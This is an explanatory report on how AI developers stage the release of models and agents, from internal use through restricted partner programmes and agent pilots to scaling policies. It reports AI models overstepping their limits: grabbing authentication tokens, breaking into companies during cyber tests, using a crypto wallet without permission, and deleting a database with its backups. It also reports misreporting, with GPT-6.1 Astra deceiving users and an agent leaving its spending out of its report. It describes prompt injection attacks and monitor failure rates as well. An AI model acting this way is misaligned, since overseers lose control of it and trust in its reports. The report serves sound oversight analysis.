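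METR had similar doubts about a different danger, that models will speed up AI research faster than people can keep it safe. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects this to become a possible problem once AI has doubled the pace of progress. In August the company said it had not reached that point, but with less confidence than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer measured improvements in the models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

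The staff survey behind Anthropic's February assessment shows how hard this is to measure. METR objected to its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also pointed out that AI could add to the danger by speeding up research substantially, well before it automated the whole job. For this risk, the relevant event is a change in how staff do research, which may happen months before a release or without one.

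METR also ran a pilot study of the risks from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

### Reasons to start with staff

Developers can fairly reply that someone has to use a new model first, and that their own staff are a sensible choice. Staff are few compared with the public, and the company knows who they are. It can log what they do, ask them what went wrong and withdraw the model quickly. Kwon and Casper similarly explain the weaker safeguards by noting that the company controls the environment and that the users are employees rather than anonymous strangers.

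This is a good argument about misuse, because an employee who asks for help with a cyberattack takes a much greater personal risk than someone with a throwaway account. It is less convincing for contractors, whose numbers can be large, as Anthropic's 133 million conversations suggest. It is also weak for harmful action by the model itself. One employee can start many agents, each with access to important systems, so the number of staff is a poor measure of how much the model is doing.

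Internal use also reveals faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of an agent's whole course of action, and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

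Anthropic had a similar experience. IST notes that the most concerning behaviour of Mythos Preview appeared only in monitored internal use, after the 24-hour review. Nearly all of the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and Anthropic described the final model as greatly improved. With Opus 4.6, the company saw "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens in internal pilot usage", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. Authentication tokens let a program into an account or system. If Anthropic had sent either model straight to customers, the customers might have discovered these problems instead.

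So internal use can protect the public if somebody monitors it. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of Anthropic's August report, agrees that internal pilots are valuable if the company monitors them properly. But he doubts that Anthropic would notice a serious problem, since it found the break-ins from its cyber tests only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records. His list of the report's disclosures also includes an instance of unrestricted, unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Logs help in working out what an agent did, but they can help prevent harm only if a person or an automated system reads them in time to intervene.

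The benefit also depends on how much the company lets a model do while staff are still learning about it. Researchers can discover that an agent collects credentials without giving it credentials for important systems. Anthropic has since promised to wait briefly before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones, which would give staff some time to find faults first. OpenAI's pause went further in one respect, because it took a model away from staff who already had it.

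## Releases to selected organisations and releases labelled experimental

A developer usually gives a new model first to its own staff, then to organisations it has chosen or to members of the public who know the product is unfinished. The developer can still cut these outside users off, because the model runs on the developer's computers or those of its cloud providers. But it has much less control over them than over employees, and it may never learn what they did with the model's answers. Since late 2022, developers have differed widely in whether they finished their safety checks and published the results before giving outsiders access.

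### Microsoft's early Bing chatbot

Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its own products, including the Bing search engine. In 2021 the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models. Microsoft says that certain levels of ability trigger a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment", and that GPT-4 was among the models reviewed.

People in India may have used GPT-4 before that review took place. The Indian newspaper Madhyamam, summarising an investigation by The New Yorker, reports that Microsoft tested the model on Bing in India without the safety board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Tasha McCauley, then a director of OpenAI, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Microsoft first told The New York Times that the tests had not involved GPT-4. After The New Yorker published its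 account, Microsoft confirmed that they had.

The trial's users were members of the public, and Microsoft's description of the review doesn't exempt small trials. The trial may have gone ahead because testing in one country can feel like something less than a release. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, Microsoft was publicly testing a chatbot called "Sidney" in India in November 2022, and it already had problems like those that made headlines three months later. It isn't certain that every version of Sidney ran on GPT-4, but Microsoft had evidence of these problems before it launched the chatbot more widely.

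Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023. Anyone could try a few queries, and people who wanted more could sign up for a preview that Microsoft planned to extend to millions within weeks (Fortune, 2023). According to The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, OpenAI warned Microsoft about moving too fast. In long conversations, the chatbot insisted that false information was correct and tried to persuade users to leave their spouses. Microsoft responded by limiting each conversation to five turns.

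In mid-March Microsoft opened the chatbot to everyone and disclosed, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2023), that the preview had been running an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-4 the same month. So during at least five weeks of the six months OpenAI spent preparing GPT-4 for release, outsiders were using it without knowing it was GPT-4.

The preview helped Microsoft find a fault that appeared mainly in long conversations and partly fix it before opening the service to everyone. But the company could have learned of the fault from the Indian trial, which involved far fewer people, if it had reviewed the results before starting the preview.

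### Deep research and Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 2 February 2025, OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, first to subscribers on its $200-a-month Pro plan (*Introducing deep research*, 2025). The essay *We're in Deep Research* pointed out that the launch came without a system card or any account of safety testing, although OpenAI had published a card for a smaller model two days earlier. The essay said the tool was probably safe but questioned how anyone would know.

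OpenAI published its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) on 25 February, the day it extended the tool to its $20 plan (Willison, 2025). In the card, the company wrote that it had completed safety tests and governance reviews before the Pro launch, and had used the time before the wider release for more human and automated testing. If so, only the publication of the main checks was late. The 23-day delay still mattered, because this was the first model OpenAI had rated "medium" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's policy allowed it to release medium-risk models, so the rating would not have stopped the launch, but Pro users and outside researchers could not examine the rating until the card appeared.

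The card also covers prompt injection, an attack in which a web page contains hidden instructions that an agent mistakes for its user's. In one group of OpenAI's tests, which used images as well as text, such instructions changed part of the agent's answer 18.5% of the time before OpenAI added protections and 2.6% afterwards. OpenAI also stopped the agent from visiting web addresses it had made up, because an attacker could use such an address to carry private information out of a conversation. OpenAI expected some real attacks to be more advanced than those in its tests.

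OpenAI limited its release of Deep Research by price and by usage. Pro subscribers had 100 queries a month, later raised to 120, while users on the cheaper plans got ten (eWeek's *OpenAI Expands Deep Research to All Paying ChatGPT Users*). A high price limits the number of users, but the developer still doesn't learn who they are or what they want. A petition, *Demand for Immediate Release of OpenAI's Deep Research System Card*, asked whether OpenAI was assuming that Pro users posed no risk. A malicious Pro subscriber could in fact have done more with the tool than one on a cheaper plan, because Pro allowed ten times as many queries.

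Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 without a safety document. Critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024 (Fortune, 2025). A six-page model card followed on 16 April. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said that a detailed technical report would come only once the 2.5 series was generally available, with separate reports on dangerous abilities.

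Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". Its defence relied on the experimental label. Gülen (2025) explains in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. In August, British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments" in a letter reported by Fortune (2025).

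The label was also easy to change. Google's April card called the March model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview". In a later update, Google renamed that version "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" and gave the name "Preview" to a May version. The new names may well have been clearer for customers, but they didn't change the model's abilities or who had used it. If a duty to publish depends on the label, the developer can therefore choose when the duty begins.

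Failing to publish a document about testing is weaker evidence of danger than failing to test. Google may have tested Gemini 2.5 Pro thoroughly before March, as OpenAI says it did with deep research. But for about three weeks in each case, people outside the company could not tell whether it had tested the model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic took a stricter approach when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic called the release a "gated research preview". It charged $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens, but set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover usage.

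Anthropic was holding the model back largely because of its skill at cyberattacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports outside tests of that skill. An early version was the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, which the testers estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. They concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended business network by itself. However, it did not complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox.

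Finding software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, so Anthropic wanted defenders to have the model first. The terms restricted partners to cybersecurity work, which included searching their own code for flaws, writing repairs, checking new software before release, and testing their defences by attacking them. By early June the initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements before getting access.

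The 10,000 flaws are good evidence that the programme was useful, but they don't show how much safer the partners' software became. Anthropic said the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and repairing flaws. Until someone repairs a flaw, an attacker with a similar model may find it too.

Anthropic published nearly 250 pages of tests and analysis on the day it announced the programme, so most partners could read its findings before they began using the model. Some outsiders had started sooner, with the less reliable early versions that Anthropic's staff were also using. These outside pilots produced no reports of serious incidents, though they were small. Anthropic chose to withhold the model from general release, but noted that its formal safety policy had not required this.

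Partners worked with fewer safeguards than the public would later have. Anthropic ran automated filters to detect three kinds of cyber activity, ranging from clearly prohibited uses, such as writing computer worms, to ordinary searches for flaws. These filters alerted Anthropic but did not block anything, because blocking would have interfered with the partners' defensive work. Anthropic relied instead on vetting partners and being able to see what they did. Filters for chemical and biological weapons stayed on.

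Releasing the model only to selected partners was a sensible way to limit misuse, but it did less to prevent harm from the model's own mistakes. Anthropic had chosen partners with important software, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A reckless agent with permission to change such software could also do a lot of damage, even if everyone at the partner organisation was honest. Anthropic urged partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause hard-to-reverse harm, and to be careful about leaving it unmonitored. This made the partners responsible for much of the pilot's safety.

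In its 2 June announcement, Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards good enough for a general release of such abilities. One week later it released Claude Fable 5, which Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* as the first model of this class open to everyone. In *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Axios notes how quickly the company went from treating the technology as too disruptive for existing safeguards to selling a version of it.

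Anthropic chose a blunt safeguard for Fable 5. It passes requests about certain cybersecurity or biology topics to an older model, Opus 4.8. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also reports that vetted users could get the same new model with some safeguards removed, under the name Mythos 5. Anthropic has kept this arrangement. As of November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic vets customers before giving them access to its riskier abilities.

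### OpenAI's restricted releases in 2026

OpenAI used a similar arrangement in the opposite order. It released GPT-5.5 to the public in April 2026 with its usual safeguards, and two weeks later began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for people who defend critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary users get the standard model, which may refuse to write code that exploits a known flaw. Vetted defenders get a version that will write such code for testing repairs. A smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which will also attack live systems they are authorised to test.

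OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests than the public model, GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much more capable. In return, the company asked users to provide stronger proof of identity, secure their accounts better and keep to approved uses. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software flaws. By May, therefore, the public could use a model with roughly the abilities that Anthropic was restricting to about 50 organisations, and the refusals and filters around it kept attackers from using those abilities.

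OpenAI began a restricted release of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, and that it had told the government who they were. The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners had access through Amazon's cloud service. In the system card published with the preview, OpenAI treated the model as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk.

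Unlike Anthropic's partners, OpenAI's had to work with the blocking filters switched on. OpenAI wanted to learn whether the filters would stop misuse without getting in the way of normal work, and it warned partners to expect some mistaken refusals and delays. Because partners tried the safeguards along with the model, the trial was closer to a general release than the Mythos Preview programme was. A trial with 20 trusted organisations can show whether filters frustrate honest users, but it reveals much less about whether they stop misuse. To test that, OpenAI relied on hired testers and on automated attacks that used over 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

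OpenAI took part in the process but objected to it, arguing that government control of access should not become the long-term default because it keeps good tools from users and defenders. The preview lasted 13 days. OpenAI opened Sol to the public on 9 July, after the Trump administration approved a broad release (Quartz, 2026).

The preview's limits applied only to customers, so they did not restrict what OpenAI's own agents, some of them running on Sol, could reach in the cyber tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face that July.

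### Limited and general releases compared

| Release | Users under the limit or label | Abilities compared with general release | Safeguards compared with general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing in India, late 2022 | Bing users in one country | Early GPT-4 in at least some tests | Unclear; no clearance from the joint safety board, reportedly |
| Bing preview, February 2023 | People who signed up, with millions planned | An early version of the same model | No five-turn limit at first |
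| Deep research, February 2025 | Subscribers paying $200 a month | The same tool, with more queries per user | Similar, but with less testing and no published card |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, March 2025 | The public | An earlier version of the model | Unclear; no safety document for three weeks |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | Cyber abilities that the public Fable 5 withholds | Cyber filters that monitored without blocking |
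| GPT-5.5-Cyber, May 2026 | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure | About the same as the public GPT-5.5 | Fewer refusals, stricter identity checks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Reportedly 20 partners through Amazon | The same | Similar blocking filters |

Only the three releases from 2026 greatly reduced the number of strangers with access. The experimental label on Gemini did not reduce it at all. The 2026 figures understate use because they count organisations. Microsoft or Google might give a model to thousands of employees, each running several agents. Anthropic says its partners were using Mythos Preview on a large scale within weeks.

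Giving a model to fewer strangers should reduce misuse, and a developer with 50 known customers can investigate odd behaviour in a way that it can't with millions. It can also contact each customer if it has to withdraw the model. A limited release mainly makes withdrawal less disruptive, since fewer people have come to depend on the model. It speeds up withdrawal less than one might expect, because a developer can switch off any model that it hosts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records that the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security. The order also covered the restricted Mythos 5, which Anthropic later restored to a set of US organisations before the government lifted the controls.

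Limiting which customers can use a model does not change its abilities. It also does not protect the weights, which thieves could have been trying to steal since training. Outsiders may also gain access to the model without stealing its weights. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a handful of people in a private online forum did so, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) adds that one of them worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and that the group still had access when the story broke two weeks later.

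The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems. This was much less serious than a theft of the weights, because Anthropic still controlled the model and could shut the group out once it knew of the access. But the episode weakens the main reason for relaxing safeguards in a limited release. Anthropic had left its cyber filters in monitoring mode because it trusted the partners, and an intruder who gets into such a programme may get the less guarded version of the model.

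Anthropic now keeps customers' Mythos data for 30 days by default to check for misuse. Some vetted security customers with an earlier agreement that Anthropic would store nothing can keep that exemption for Mythos 5.2. The exemption lasts until a new system is ready to run the checks on data held in the customer's own systems.

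## Trials of agents with real accounts and tools

A trial with few users can still affect many other people if the model acts for those users instead of only answering them. An agent connected to someone's email can write to everyone in the address book, and an agent that can make payments can buy from strangers. An agent may also be able to delete files or publish a web page. Vetting the users carefully, as in the Mythos Preview programme, does little to protect other people from an agent's mistakes.

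OpenAI and Anthropic have let outsiders use agents with real accounts and tools since 2024. Their trials have usually begun with a small group, narrow permissions and frequent requests for approval. Both companies have since relaxed all of these limits.

### The steps of one action

OpenAI's current agents of this kind are dots, assistants in ChatGPT that keep working between conversations. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a user whose new television has dropped in price by $300. The dot notices the lower price, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The job might run as follows:

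1. The user tells the agent to look for savings and connects the email account that holds the receipt.
2. The agent reads the receipt and the shop's policy page. Other people wrote both of these.
3. The model decides from everything it has read what to request, from whom, and which personal details to include.
4. The agent shows the user the request and waits for approval.
5. The agent submits the request, and the shop receives it.
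6. If something is wrong, the user tries to undo it.

The confirmation in the fourth step is the user's last chance to stop a mistake before it reaches anyone else. Developers have to choose which actions need confirmation. Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, had instructions to ask before the final step of any task with outside effects, such as sending a message or deleting something, but not before adding an item to a shopping cart (Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*). Whether the user can undo a mistake afterward depends on the action. A user can probably withdraw a mistaken refund request, but can't take back an email that a stranger has read.

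### Prompt injection

Prompt injection, which OpenAI tested for in deep research, hides instructions in content that a model reads. It is possible because the model receives both the user's request and the web page's contents as input and has to determine which instructions to follow. Anthropic warns that any web page, embedded document or advertisement could carry such instructions.

In one of Anthropic's tests, reported by SiliconANGLE (2025), a malicious email claimed that messages needed to be deleted for security reasons. Claude read it while processing the user's inbox and deleted the user's emails without asking for confirmation. Such an attacker needs only the user's email address, not an account with the AI developer or a place in the pilot.

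A hijacked agent may also harm people outside the pilot. It could forward private messages that other people sent to the user, or write to the user's contacts, who would have good reason to trust a message from a familiar address. None of these people agreed to take part in a trial, just as Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's cyber tests.

### Computer use and Operator

Anthropic opened a public beta of "computer use" in October 2024, which let developers have Claude look at screenshots of a computer and control its mouse and keyboard. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, recalled a few months later that the feature had fallen to prompt injection "at the first hurdle".

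OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025 as a research preview for a small group of users. Operator worked in a web browser, where it could order groceries, book tables and manage email. Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model without its planned safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrong food order, and a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

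OpenAI estimated that having Operator ask users for confirmation reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. In a separate test of 607 tasks, the agent asked for confirmation 92% of the time when it should have. The benefit also depends on the user reading the question. OpenAI trained Operator to refuse some tasks, including bank transactions. On sensitive sites such as email, the agent paused if the user stopped watching.

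OpenAI tested the model's susceptibility to prompt injection on 31 scenarios that had worked against earlier versions. The attacks succeeded in 62% of the scenarios without safeguards and in 23% with the final version. OpenAI's staff judged only one of the remaining failures to be truly concerning. A separate monitor, which paused the agent when it detected an attack, missed one of 77 attempts and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 normal screens. These were good results on known attacks, but OpenAI expected attackers to invent new ones.

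In March 2025 OpenAI offered the model to selected developers through its API. This expanded the permissions as well as the group of users, because developers could change the model's basic instructions and run it outside a browser. OpenAI warned that the model was less reliable outside a browser and that a successful prompt injection could do more damage. In May it replaced Operator's model with one based on its newer o3 but kept the same general approach to safety.

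### Claude for Chrome

In August 2025, Anthropic began a pilot of Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude act inside a user's browser, with 1,000 Max plan subscribers who joined through a waiting list. Its staff had already used early versions to manage calendars, draft emails and handle expense reports. Anthropic said it still had to fix some vulnerabilities before general release.

Anthropic had tested the extension with 123 attacks across 29 scenarios. When Claude acted without safeguards or human approval, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. New safeguards reduced this to 11.2%. On a smaller group of browser-specific attacks, they reduced the success rate from 35.7% to zero, according to *Anthropic Pilots Claude for Chrome with Safety Controls*.

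Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that such agents should be released without completely reliable protection. Anthropic had measured the rate in an autonomous mode that it did not recommend. By default, users had to confirm risky actions and choose which sites Claude could visit. Willison's criticism is still fair for anyone who switched to autonomous mode, since one successful attack may be enough to empty an inbox.

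The measured rate has since fallen sharply, and Anthropic now reports that fewer than 0.08% of attacks succeed against the extension, called Claude in Chrome, when it runs on Claude Opus 4.8. The newer test uses a different set of attacks, which combines techniques known to work. Both figures measure the chance that a single attack succeeds, but the number of successes also depends on how many agents encounter it. A much safer agent can therefore cause nearly as much total harm once many more people use it. An attack that reached all 1,000 pilot users would have hijacked about 112 agents at the earlier rate of 11.2%, while one that reached 100,000 users would hijack about 80 at 0.08%.

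### From human to automatic approval

Anthropic has also given Claude more autonomy. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for most subscribers to Claude Code, its coding agent, and in October it announced the same default for most of its other apps. In auto mode, a second AI system reviews each action, allowing safe ones and blocking those that look destructive or irreversible. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for another way or asks the user.

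Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues for this change on the grounds that people had largely stopped reading the confirmation requests. Users approved 97% of them. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

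The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own data at stake, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, since it found that customers using auto mode completed more work. Even so, the gap is large enough to cast doubt on OpenAI's estimate that confirmations removed 90% of the risk in Operator. A request on every action may protect users less than a rare request about something important. When Claude asked users to approve a whole plan, they rejected it 39% of the time.

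Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer and 19.03% with full access and no reviewer. The testers did not include the protections built into either company's browser extension, and OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results. The comparison therefore covers only the versions tested, and both companies have since released newer models.

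Automatic review also makes mistakes. Apollo Research attacked the reviewer with deliberately difficult cases, and it missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had improved it. Anthropic still recommends that a person check high-stakes changes to live systems.

### An office shop and a journalist's assistant

In some trials, an agent runs a whole activity. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. Customers talked the model into discounts, and it sold some goods for less than they cost and told people to pay into an account it had made up.

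The trial used real money but was well contained. The customers were mostly Anthropic staff, who knew they were dealing with an AI, and the shop could lose no more than its modest funds. A single-question test would probably miss errors like the agent's, because they came from repeated dealings with people who wanted something.

An agent that works for one person in an ordinary job has a less predictable set of contacts. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, tried a dot on his own work in September 2026. It declined a radio invitation that clashed with his schedule, answered a bookkeeper's questions, drafted an email to a lawyer and used his lease and budget records to help complete a document for an insurance broker. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises his account and reports that he was impressed. The trial had only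 one user, but the dot's work reached at least four outsiders, and an error in the insurance document could have cost Newton money long after the trial.

### The staged launch of dots

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, agents that each have their own cloud computer and work through the apps their users connect. Users set rules for what a dot may do on its own, and *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a separate check before a dot acts. The day before the launch, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done. Dots ran on GPT-6 Astra instead.

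The launch widened in several stages:

| Date in 2026 | Users | Permissions and autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | Adults on the Pro and Business Premium plans in supported countries; a beta for Enterprise customers, off by default | Work in connected apps, within the user's rules |
| 28 October | Pro users in the US | Dots can text their users without being asked |
| 13 November | Pro users in the US | Dots can make purchases, with approval for each one |
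| 20 November | Some subscribers to the $20 Plus plan | No announced change |
| 2 December | Plus users worldwide; European users; Enterprise customers by default | Dots can sign in to websites with saved passwords |

The September and October entries come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (Dent, 2026) reported the November test on the Plus plan.

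For the first two months, OpenAI mostly added new permissions and new users at separate times. It gave the ability to pay to American Pro users first, and later to American Plus users. But on 2 December it both added saved-password sign-in and opened dots to Plus users. If the number of harmful errors rises, it will be harder to tell whether the new permission or the new users caused the increase.

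The sign-in feature also lets a single approval cover a whole session. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that once the user approves the first login, the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears it. The model never sees passwords stored in 1Password, an outside password manager, but a hijacked dot could still misuse the account while it is logged in. OpenAI says its defences against hidden instructions reduce this risk but do not remove it.

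OpenAI had reasons besides safety for launching dots gradually. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports Altman saying that dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help OpenAI learn how people used them. When OpenAI expanded access in December, it credited more efficient models and said that work with Pro users had made dots more reliable (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Outsiders can't check that general claim as easily as the error counts OpenAI published for Operator. OpenAI had also begun sending some tasks to cheaper models in November, so Plus users received a slightly different version of dots from the one Pro users had first tried.

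### Learning from real use

Developers argue that some failures appear only in real use. When OpenAI's testers examined Operator, they avoided tasks that could cause real harm and sometimes used mock websites and emails, so OpenAI acknowledged that their findings might not cover the worst cases. Users also bring tasks and combinations of apps that no tester thought of. Anthropic learned from its customers' behaviour that people approve nearly every request, which it could not have discovered by testing the model alone.

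But many of the failures that developers have described in detail came from tests. OpenAI found Operator's 13 errors by giving it sample tasks, and Anthropic itself wrote the email that led Claude to delete an inbox. Anthropic's study of dangerous commands changed only the text on the testers' screens, so nothing dangerous could run. A developer should first use tests like these to look for known kinds of failure. The argument for real use is convincing for the remaining kinds, provided that the failures do little harm and mainly affect people who accepted the risk.

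Claude for Chrome came close to meeting the second condition for its users. They applied to join, and Anthropic published the attack rates when it announced the pilot. Consent is less clear for dots in large organisations. In September Enterprise customers had to switch dots on, but since December they have been on by default. An employer's decision also isn't consent from the employees and clients whose messages a dot may read.

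Spending limits contain losses only if the payment system enforces them. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a research agent had used a test cryptocurrency wallet without permission and left the spending out of its report (Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*). An agent's own report of its spending is therefore not enough to enforce a limit. ChatGPT Wallet, the payment system for dots, hides the user's card details from the agent and requires a security check such as Face ID for every purchase. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) adds that eligible purchases keep the card's usual protections in a dispute. Users probably give a Face ID check more attention than a click, but they could become careless about it too, and a fixed cap would still limit spending if they did.

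Whether an agent's actions can be reversed also depends on what it can access. In *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, Lambert (2026) recalls a company founder's account of a coding agent that deleted the company's live database and all of its backups with one command. In another case, an agent kept deleting a Meta employee's emails after she had told it to stop. Neither was a developer's pilot, but in a pilot too, backups make a deletion reversible only if the agent can't delete them, and a stop button has to work even if the model doesn't comply. Lambert recommends putting such controls in the software around the model, because the model may ignore or lose track of an instruction.

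Third parties are the hardest to protect, since they can neither consent nor set limits. A developer can have the agent write drafts for the user to send, or let it contact only people who have joined the trial. With OpenAI's texting feature for dots, a dot can text only its own user, and only that user can text it. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI now plans to give dots their own email addresses. Unless OpenAI restricts who can write to those addresses, strangers will be able to send instructions directly to an agent that can log in to its user's accounts.

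## What triggers safety checks in developers' own policies

OpenAI can decide for itself when dots are ready for their own email addresses. Developers also make most of the decisions about earlier stages, and the largest developers have written policies for them. In such a policy, a company lists the abilities it considers most dangerous, the safeguards each one requires, and when those safeguards must be ready. If they don't have to be ready until public release, the policy would not have required them in time for most of the incidents of 2026, which happened during training, tests or internal use.

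### Anthropic's policy before the 2026 rewrite

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company had measures to keep the risk acceptable. On paper, this condition applied to training as well as release.

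Anthropic's deployment standards covered both customers and "internal users (i.e., our employees)", and its security standards were meant to protect model weights from development onward. For models that needed the stricter of its two existing standards, Anthropic required intensive attempts to break the safeguards before making a system generally available. For internal use, safety testing and trusted outside users, it required access controls and monitoring instead.

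The thresholds covered weapons and AI research. A model would cross the lower weapons threshold if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It would cross the lower research threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then also have to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level, which made this threshold the most relevant to internal use.

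Anthropic decided whether a model had crossed a threshold in steps:

1. It ran preliminary tests to see whether the model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. A model qualified if it represented at least four times the effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. It also qualified once six months of further training and other improvements had accumulated.
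2. If the model qualified, Anthropic had to show through fuller tests that it was unlikely to reach any threshold.
3. If Anthropic could not show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold and strengthen its safeguards.

The last step put the burden of proof on the company, since an unclear result counted against the model. But all the steps measured the model's abilities, and changing its permissions did not trigger them. If a model had already passed and staff then connected it to the company's training systems, Anthropic did not have to reassess it until the six months were up, unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, asked for an assessment.

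Anthropic's policy also had no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic listed them as an ability to study and promised "either pre- or post-deployment testing". The policy still had no cyber threshold in July 2026, which helps explain why it did not require Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview. The models that broke into real companies during Anthropic's cyber tests were not subject to a cyber threshold either.

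### Internal models under version 3.4

Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. It said that if one developer paused alone, companies with weaker protections might set the pace. It therefore separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps this division.

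Anthropic's policy now mainly requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover every publicly deployed model, and any internal model that Anthropic has determined could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes "any internal models that we are deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research".

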